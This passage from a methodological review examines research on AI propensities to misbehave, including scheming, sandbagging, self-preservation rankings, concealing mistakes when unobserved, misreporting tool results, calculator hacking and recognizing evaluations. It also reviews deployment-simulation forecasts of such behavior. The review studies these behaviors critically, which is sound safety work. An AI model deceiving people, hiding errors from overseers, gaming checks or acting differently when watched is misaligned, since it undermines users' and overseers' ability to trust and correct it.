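Critics object first to the use of anecdotes as evidence. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lies to him to get past a test meant to block bots. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. *Propensity Inference* largely avoids this problem because it reports counts for every model and environment, and the experimenters registered their research questions and much of the analysis in advance.

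The second objection is that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did so, as would be expected if they were simply following instructions. A factorial experiment has built-in controls because it compares answers with a factor switched on to answers with it off. But *Propensity Inference* doesn't fully rule out instruction-following as an explanation. It classes a goal in the system prompt as strategic and an order to avoid misaligned acts as non-strategic, though both are instructions that the models may simply have obeyed. Classing goal instructions as non-strategic would lower the strategic share.

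Summerfield and colleagues also find the theory behind scheming research weak, and they suggest a control that replaces a menacing story with a harmless one while keeping the conflict. A model that receives conflicting instructions about being shut down may waver between them. It may also waver if it is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better, which nobody would consider a threat. None of the 12 factors makes this change. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that they have no explicit account of what the models believe or aim at, and that they used their own judgment to sort the factors into strategic and non-strategic.

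The last complaint is about language that credits models with human intentions, such as saying a model "pretends". The term "unsanctioned behavior" is clearly better. However, AISI's summary goes further than the paper when it says the results support reading earlier cases as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment", since the paper says it has no direct evidence on that question.

Some safety researchers would argue that a model able to scheme is dangerous however unlikely it is to do so. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the danger is very different if the model is fully compliant, because people can then tell it not to scheme. Instructions against misaligned acts do have a strong effect, which fits this view but doesn't show that they would always work.

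A more direct test is to look for an interaction between factors. If a model misbehaves in order to achieve a goal, whether the misbehavior would work should affect its behavior more when it has a goal than when it has none. Järviniemi and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind. But their check was brief and exploratory, and estimates of interactions are less precise than those of single factors, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

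## Whether preferences survive a change of task or role

If a model values one outcome more than another, its choices should favor that outcome whether it is writing a school essay or a news article. Unlike a threat, a goal or an instruction, this change of task gives the model no obvious reason to choose differently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large language models have value systems of roughly this kind. They found that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit together as if the model ranked all the outcomes on one scale. The fit was better for more capable models, and the scale barely changed when the researchers reworded the question.

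### Inferring utilities from choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favor a letter when two options are close. In such cases, GPT-4o often favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often favored "B".

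A utility is a number that stands for how strongly a model favors an outcome. Since a model doesn't always make the same choice, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome $o$ varies around a mean $\mu_o$ with variance $\sigma_o^2$, following a bell curve. On each occasion, the outcome with the higher utility wins. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

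$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$.

In situation 10 of the invented data, the assistant conceals its mistake half the time, which implies that disclosure and concealment have equal mean utilities. In situation 9 it conceals the mistake 24% of the time, which implies that the mean utility of disclosure is 0.71 units higher, where one unit is the denominator of the formula. In situation 3 it conceals the mistake 2% of the time, and the difference is 2.05 units.

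Evidence of coherence comes from fitting many pairs with the same set of utilities, because the formula can turn any single rate into a gap. Suppose all outcomes have the same variance, and a model chooses A over B 76% of the time and B over C just as often. Each gap is 0.7 units, so the gap between A and C has to be 1.4, and the model should choose A over C 92% of the time. If it usually chooses C instead, no set of utilities fits all three rates. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles of this kind made up less than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models.

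They also calculated exchange rates. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

to the utilities of different quantities $N$, then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Exchange rates are very sensitive to the fitted utilities. If two goods have the same slope $a$, equal utility requires $N_X/N_Y = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$, so a shift of only $0.7a$ in one intercept doubles or halves the exchange rate.

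Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings of the question and with different labels for the options. They also placed the question after long extracts from software engineering work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these conditions. However, the extracts were unrelated to the choice, and none of the other changes gave the model a different task to perform while choosing.

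### The same choices inside different writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between two options under five conditions. In four of them, they used one line before the options to tell the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and one line after the options to tell it to reason within that task. In the fifth, they gave only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose, but the general pattern was the same when it had to answer immediately. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

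In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on four matters of opinion (such as which has "better vibes") and two of fact (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). They tested whether the choices differed significantly between each pair of framings, and repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrases and different temperatures.

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Comparisons | Significant | Share |
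|---|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 60 | 22 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 5% |

At the 5% threshold, about one comparison in twenty passes by luck, so chance alone would explain the result for temperature. It could also explain the result for paraphrases, since three or more out of 30 independent comparisons would pass by luck about one time in five, but it can't explain 22 out of 60.

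For writing tasks, the share of comparisons that showed a significant difference ranged from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Overall, opinions shifted somewhat more often than factual judgments, but Claude's factual judgments shifted more often than its opinions. Its answers about democracy differed in eight of ten comparisons and its answers about life expectancy in six of ten. A model can hardly have a preference about which country has the higher life expectancy, so some of the shifts probably reflect how it reasons in different genres rather than what it values.

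A count of significant results also doesn't measure how large the shifts are. The gap in average rank between richer "Global North" countries and the rest moved by 1.9 places out of 15 between framings on matters of opinion, and by 0.4 on matters of fact.

The other experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes involving human life, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the AI's own survival. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between framings, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death in that region when the framing was a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three framings.

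Trhlik and colleagues found the highest share of significant rank changes for animals (34%), followed by human life (24%), self-preservation (22%), money (20%) and the power of AI systems (19%). The share was much lower, at 7%, for world events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. These figures only partly support their statement that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the areas of most concern for safety.

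Exchange rates moved the most. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest.

### Why the order can hold while exchange rates move

The two studies changed different things. Mazeika and colleagues reworded the question or added irrelevant text. Both groups found that paraphrasing had little effect, but they disagree about whether this stability makes the utilities a property of the model. A test of rewording can't answer that question.

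They also rely on different statistics. When a list contains both nuclear war and the gift of a dollar, almost any sensible ranking will put them far apart, and these large differences dominate a correlation. A high rank correlation can therefore miss large changes in behavior. In the invented data, a change of context that swapped the rates in situations 9 and 10 would double concealment in one and halve it in the other, but the rank correlation between the old and new rates would still be 0.99. If the change instead doubled the odds of concealment in every situation, the correlation would be exactly 1.

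The factor of 2.47 probably makes the instability look larger than it is. It is the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest, so sampling noise alone would push it above 1, and testing more framings could only raise it. The typical factor between two framings was 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also define an exchange rate differently from *Utility Engineering*. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's utility by another's. The result can be read as a number of lives only if saving two lives is worth twice as much as saving one, whereas the logarithmic curve in *Utility Engineering* assumes that each doubling adds the same amount. Dividing by a utility close to zero also produces a huge and unstable number, which may explain why the factor exceeds 150 for 5% of Mistral Small 4's pairs. Exchange rates clearly depend on the framing, but these results don't show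 that a model typically values a life 2.47 times as much in one genre as in another.

### A bare question is also a context

The bare question seems to influence a model's answers, as the writing tasks do. If it were neutral and the writing tasks disturbed the model's real preferences, the answers to the bare question should lie somewhere in the middle, and they often don't. All five models leaned further toward the Global North under the bare question than they did on average across the framings. In the utility experiment, the bare question was the second most unusual framing, after the Reddit post. It also produced the most hedged reasoning, in a formal style close to that of a school essay.

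A prompt that doesn't describe a situation still contains clues about what kind of text should follow. For example, a short question with two lettered options resembles a survey or an exam. A question asked without a situation is therefore one more prompt $x$ with its own rate $p(x)$, and it is special only because researchers have used it so often.

### Assigned roles and political answers

A system prompt can explicitly assign a model a role, whereas a writing task leaves open who is speaking. Mazeika and colleagues used one short sentence to tell Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, then asked it their usual questions. Changing the politician could change most of the ranking: the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

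In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured how roles affect models' political answers. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a questionnaire of 70 political statements under 12 ideological personas and one system prompt with no persona. They ran the questionnaire ten times for each model and prompt, which produced 63,700 answers. Each persona was a second-person description ("You believe...") of 70 to 250 words, and the personas ranged from moderate to radical.

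| Source of variation | Economic scale | Society scale |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The remaining 1% or so is noise. It is small partly because each score averages 70 answers.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the system prompt's share of the variance is large partly because they chose personas that span the range of political opinion. Because variance grows with the square of distance, the prompt's share would have been about 20% and the model's about 56% if the same personas had moved the models only a tenth as far on the economic scale. They cite an earlier audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance. The two results are compatible because each percentage depends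 on the set of prompts used.

The personas told the models what to believe, so the 88% to 93% also isn't evidence that models' politics drift in ordinary use. The study does show how completely the models complied. Neutral answers fell from 38% without a persona to 2% under the radical economic left persona, and only about 1% of answers were refusals, even when the prompt explicitly allowed them.

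Rewording has a smaller effect on political answers, as it does on utilities. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on real motions under several paraphrases of the instructions. Smaller models sometimes switched between voting for and against a motion, but each model's general ideological position stayed the same. The answer format may matter more. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that adding verbal labels to the ends of a response scale changed the political structure of models' answers.

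### Surveys of cultural values

Researchers often give models questions from international surveys and conclude that a model resembles the people of some country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested how much such conclusions depend on the format of the questions. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The average shift in the models' answers was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they ran the models at temperature 0, which can exaggerate small changes in probability.

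Khan and colleagues also found that the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent between two outcomes. Forcing a choice hides the difference between a strong preference and a slight lean. A model that would normally decline to rank two countries' citizens still has to pick one, and if it leans consistently one way, the fitted utilities will show a strong preference.

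Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared variation from random seeds, from wording and from the choice of model. They put ten survey questions, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion, to 12 models. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent. For model $m$ and question $q$, their noise-to-signal ratio is

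$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation across ten runs of one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' mean answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs (42%). In those cases, a single answer is weak evidence of how the model differs from the others.

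The 42% figure is conservative. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that adding the standard deviations of independent sources of noise overstates the total, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two sources were each 0.6 times the signal, adding them would give a ratio of 1.2, but the combined noise would be only 0.85 times the signal. Averaging over many prompts would also locate a model more precisely than one answer does.

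Nguyen and Ahmad placed ten of the models on a well-known map of cultural values, and all ten fell in the half that represents self-expression, where earlier studies had also put language models. They couldn't place the other two because those models refused to answer some of the questions. But a change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. So the survey supports the claim that language models tend to fall in that half, but not that a particular model resembles a particular country. All 30 prompts also told the model that it was a human being, so even the prompts in the standard tone asked it to play a role.

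### Scheming in six languages

A good translation counts as a change of wording, and Mazeika and colleagues treated it that way. But the language may also affect behavior, because developers do much of their safety training in English. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages. They used Petri, a tool in which one model improvises a conversation designed to provoke bad behavior and another scores the transcript from 1 to 10. On five behaviors related to scheming, the average score was 2.07 in English and Chinese, which probably dominate the model's training data. It was 34% higher, at 2.77, in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

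Truong and colleagues report a two-sided p-value of 0.039, but their test shuffled 30 scores, one for each behavior in each language. The hypothesis is about languages, and there are only six. Two languages can be picked from six in 15 ways, so a test that shuffled whole languages could not give a p-value below 1/15, or 0.067. Much of the gap also comes from one behavior, self-preservation, which scored the minimum in English, Chinese and Arabic but 4.4 in Vietnamese. Without it, the gap falls from 34% to 18%.

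The cause is uncertain too. The judge may be stricter in some languages, and human instructors checked only ten translated samples, in Chinese and Spanish. Because the auditing model improvises, the conversations probably differed in content as well as language. The study is a reason for developers to test models in several languages, but it isn't strong evidence that Qwen3 schemes more in Vietnamese.

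### No single preference, or one rule that responds to context

These shifts may mean that a model has no preferences of its own, only those that the current prompt produces. Or the model may have one stable rule that takes the context into account, just as a person with one set of values may be blunt with colleagues and gentle with children.

A stable rule is useful only if it is simple enough to predict behavior in untested contexts. In a trivial sense, a rule always exists, because every prompt has a fixed $p(x)$ when the weights and settings are fixed, and a complete list of prompts and their rates would describe the model perfectly.

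Suppose situations 9 and 10 in the invented data are the only ones where nobody will check the assistant's work. The assistant conceals its mistake in 37% of answers in those two situations and 3% in the other eight. The average of 10% describes neither group. "It conceals mistakes when nobody will check" is a better description, and the experimenter can test it by writing new situations of both kinds. If the new rates are also near 37% and 3%, the assistant has a stable disposition that depends on oversight. If they are scattered, the description only fits the original ten situations.

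Several of the shifts are similar across models. All five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* moved toward the Global South when writing a vlog. Bućan and colleagues found that the most extreme authoritarian persona changed seven models' answers to individual questions in similar ways, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the moderate version of that persona. Models from different companies may share these patterns because they were trained on similar text or because they are all skilled at imitating a genre or persona, so the patterns don't show that each model has its own values and adapts them to the circumstances.

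Coherent utilities can't settle the question either. The procedure that gives a ranking for GPT-4o also gives one when Llama 3.3 70B simulates Trump, and nobody would conclude that Llama holds Trump's values. Coherent answers under one prompt could come from the role that the prompt suggests.

A better test would fit the utilities on some framings and predict the choices in others. An experimenter could describe each framing by a few features, such as its formality and audience, and estimate how these features shift the utilities. If this model predicted the held-out choices clearly better than a single set of utilities did, that would support a context-dependent rule. Trhlik and colleagues have released their data, but five framings are too few to estimate the effects of several features, so the test would need dozens.

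The evidence so far suggests that models rank very different outcomes in roughly the same order across most tasks, as long as nobody assigns them a role. Their choices between similar outcomes, such as lives saved in different regions, depend heavily on the task. Claims that a model favors particular countries or its own survival usually concern these close comparisons, so they most need testing in several contexts.

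### Whether answers predict actions

All of these studies describe outcomes or opinions to a model and record what it writes. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent. The assessments they criticize include the work on utility engineering.

Their example is a model that learns that its developer will soon replace it. In a questionnaire, researchers tell the model this plainly, add that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A real agent might find the news in a cheerful email, among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself. To do so, it would have to work out a series of commands, run them and respond to the results. The software around the model, often called a scaffold,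 would also give it memory and prompt it to plan, which could change its reasoning.

The differences are real, but much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns ability. For example, one scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but not that it changes what the model tends to do. They also cite more relevant studies. In some, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

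They go too far in arguing that if a model gives different answers to equivalent descriptions of a situation, some of its predictions about its own behavior must be false. The behavior may vary too. In situation 10 of the invented data, the assistant conceals its mistake half the time. If it said in half of its questionnaire answers that it would conceal the mistake, the rate would be exactly right, even though the answers contradicted each other.

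Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is still open. In a partial test reported in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the models chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in just over 60% of cases. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the utilities still failed to predict more than a third of the answers, and the test covered only written answers.

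The objection matters less when the model's job is to write. If a newspaper uses a model to draft articles, the model's choices in those articles are the behavior of interest, and an experiment with a news framing comes close to measuring them directly. For agents, the experimenter can run each situation twice, once as a description and once in a working environment with real tools. In the invented example, the experimenter would ask the assistant what it would do in each of the ten situations and compare its answers with the observed rates. Even if the stated rates were too low throughout, a questionnaire that ranked situations 9 and 10 highest would help the experimenter decide, with little effort, which situations to build as full environments.

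## Choosing contexts that represent deployment

The 10% average in the invented data holds only if users meet the ten situations equally often. Suppose instead that situations 9 and 10, where the assistant conceals its mistake in 24% and 50% of answers, each make up 1% of use, and the other eight share the remaining 98% equally. The rates in those eight average 3.25%, so the average propensity is

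$$0.98 \times 3.25\% + 0.01 \times 24\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 3.9\%$$

The assistant hasn't changed, and neither has its rate in any situation.

| Combined share of situations 9 and 10 (invented data) | Average propensity |
|---|---|
| 2% of use | 3.9% |
| 20% of use (all ten equally common) | 10% |
| 60% of use | 23.5% |

Moving one percentage point of use from the eight milder situations to the two worst adds about a third of a point to the average. If an experimenter misjudges the share of the two worst situations by ten points, the average will be off by about 3.4 points. With the 2% mix, sampling 50 answers per situation leaves a standard error of about 0.9 points, so misjudging the mix can easily cause more error than sampling does.

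### Deciding whose use counts

The experimenter has to decide which product the claim is about. The same model may answer students in a chat app and edit files in a company's codebase, with different system prompts and tools. It also matters which users are studied, and this often depends on privacy rules. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the programming interface that other companies build on. Their main results therefore provide little evidence about how the same model would behave inside a hospital's own software.

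Rates per message and per conversation can differ several-fold. Suppose each conversation in the invented example stays in one situation and gives the assistant five independent chances to conceal a mistake. With the 2% mix, the assistant conceals a mistake in 3.9% of answers but in about 16% of conversations. Drawing messages at random also gives a conversation with 100 messages 100 times the weight of a conversation with one. Williams and colleagues draw messages, which suits a forecast of how many bad answers a product will give. A rate per user would better show how many people will receive a bad answer.

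The period matters because people use a product differently from month to month. In the OpenAI data, the rate of the typical category of misbehavior varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between that model and its successor. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain part of this weekly variation.

An average also counts every concealed mistake equally. If a concealed mistake does ten times as much damage in situations 9 and 10 as elsewhere, these two situations account for 19% of the concealed mistakes under the 2% mix but 70% of the damage. Harm weights are judgments that people will dispute, so harm-weighted figures are best published next to the plain rates.

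### Replaying real conversations

A developer preparing a release usually has a record of how people used its previous model. Deployment simulation turns this record into a test by giving the new model the openings of real past conversations and measuring what it answers. Williams and colleagues describe five steps, with $X$ for the new model and $Y$ for the one already in use:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$, after removing information that identifies people. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
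2. Have $X$ write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each one, and measure how often it occurs. The rate when $X$ continues conversations that began with $Y$, written $r(X \to Y)$, is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with $X$ and compare the rates with the forecasts.

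Every eligible message is equally likely to be selected, so common situations appear more often than rare ones, and nobody has to estimate by hand how common each situation is. The simulation stops after one answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The comparison after release is the most valuable part because it can show that the forecast a developer published for each behavior was wrong, which is rarely possible with a score on handwritten scenarios.

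### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A judge based on GPT-5 checked the conversations for 20 categories of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content and false claims to have finished a task.

The forecasts for the earlier launches were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and froze revised forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind to the results, though the team didn't make them entirely before the release.

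The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Each case is one category at one of three launches.

The simulation does have an advantage, but it is smaller than it looks, partly because the two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases. Three of those five concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts drew no unsafe answers on that topic from any of the models, so they predicted no change and were counted as wrong. The cutoff of 1.5 also depends on how much the real rate changed, which a developer can't know before release. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts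 in 16.

Across 60 pairs of category and launch, the forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because the most common misbehavior was over 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and almost any sensible forecast will get such large differences roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2.

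The size of a typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000.

The team had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates, but the data did not support it. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. The score measures the probability of the observed counts under each forecast, so a few frequent behaviors largely determine it.

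| Behavior (incidents per 100,000 answers) | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
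| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for tool results was almost exact, even though the rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was about 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have given an estimate about three times too low.

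The simulation predicted the rate better than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. That assumption is hard to beat when a new model behaves much like the old one. But developers can't use it to anticipate a change, or to estimate the rate of a behavior that nobody has measured before.

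Calculator hacking was one such behavior when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have revealed it before release. However, it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in this period, and it was fairly common. This one success is therefore weak evidence that the search would find rarer kinds.

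### Splitting the error

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment doesn't match the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on the openings of real GPT-5.4 conversations. If $r(5.4)$ is the actual rate after release, then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect environment}}$$

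Suppose a simulation of the invented assistant forecasts concealment in 2% of answers, a rerun on the openings of the assistant's later conversations gives 3%, and the actual rate is 6%. The forecast is a third of the actual rate. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 (from 2% to 3%), and the environment accounts for a factor of 2 (from 3% to 6%). The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either is small.

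For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their use of different software to generate the simulated answers, a problem they have since fixed. That would be good news, because engineers have more control over a test environment than over users' habits.

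A bias that affects every model equally matters less for comparisons. The direction forecasts compare simulated rates for the new and old models, so a shared bias cancels. For example, the simulated harassment rate barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (37.6 and 36.5 incidents per 100,000 answers), but both figures were well below the actual rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying the actual GPT-5.2 rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. Across the nine categories with published figures, the same correction lowers the typical error only modestly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

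Environments are hardest to reproduce for agents, which read files, run commands and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another language model invent the result of each tool call. To make the results more realistic, they gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

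They then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and the team had tuned their instructions against each other, so another judge might find differences that this one missed.

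OpenAI has continued to use tests of this kind. The system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes rates estimated on a production-like sample of user traffic. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a simulator's errors affect both models alike, it can support this sort of comparison more easily than a claim about the absolute rate.

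### Public data for outside researchers

Only the developer has its users' conversations, but outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between volunteers and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the final answer in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with actual rates in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

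A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100, but not to establish that a rate has doubled. The data reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the actual one, even though the original conversations came from models that had never done it.

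Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but the judge needs it to identify categories such as stating a claim the model has reasoned is false. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat represents agents poorly. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as for the others. This ratio is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories that include those six. The ratio is based on raw rates, so a few counts close to zero may have inflated it.

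Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, which no developer could do with its own private data. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, the tool that improvises test conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Petri is meant to provoke serious misbehavior, while WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality, such as how well a model handles uncertainty. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that WildChat can reveal dangerous dispositions. The check against actual rates also covers only OpenAI's models, which are the models WildChat's users were talking to, so WildChat may predict less well for other companies' models.

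For agents, Lim and Neo (2026) offer a partial substitute for real deployment contexts in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions from the public SWE-Chat collection and cut each one at a natural break. A second model then continued the session, playing the user and supplying the tool results, while steering toward a chosen temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. A judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and rated the continuation more realistic 42% of the time. In the same comparison, the judge favored the original sessions 43% of the time and tests written from scratch 29% of the time. The realism check covered only ten of the 100 sessions.

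These continuations make the context realistic, but they don't show how common that context is. The auditor creates the temptation in every session, so the results are rates given that temptation. The rates ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the temptation, and a different model had the highest rate for each of the three temptations. To turn these rates into an average propensity, a researcher would still need to know how often real users' agents find a colleague's password.

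### When the model recognizes the test

Real conversations also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether a transcript was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its behavior will be checked.

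| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about how others will check its behavior | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

All three rates for simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The detector labeled about 5.1% of the simulated transcripts as tests.

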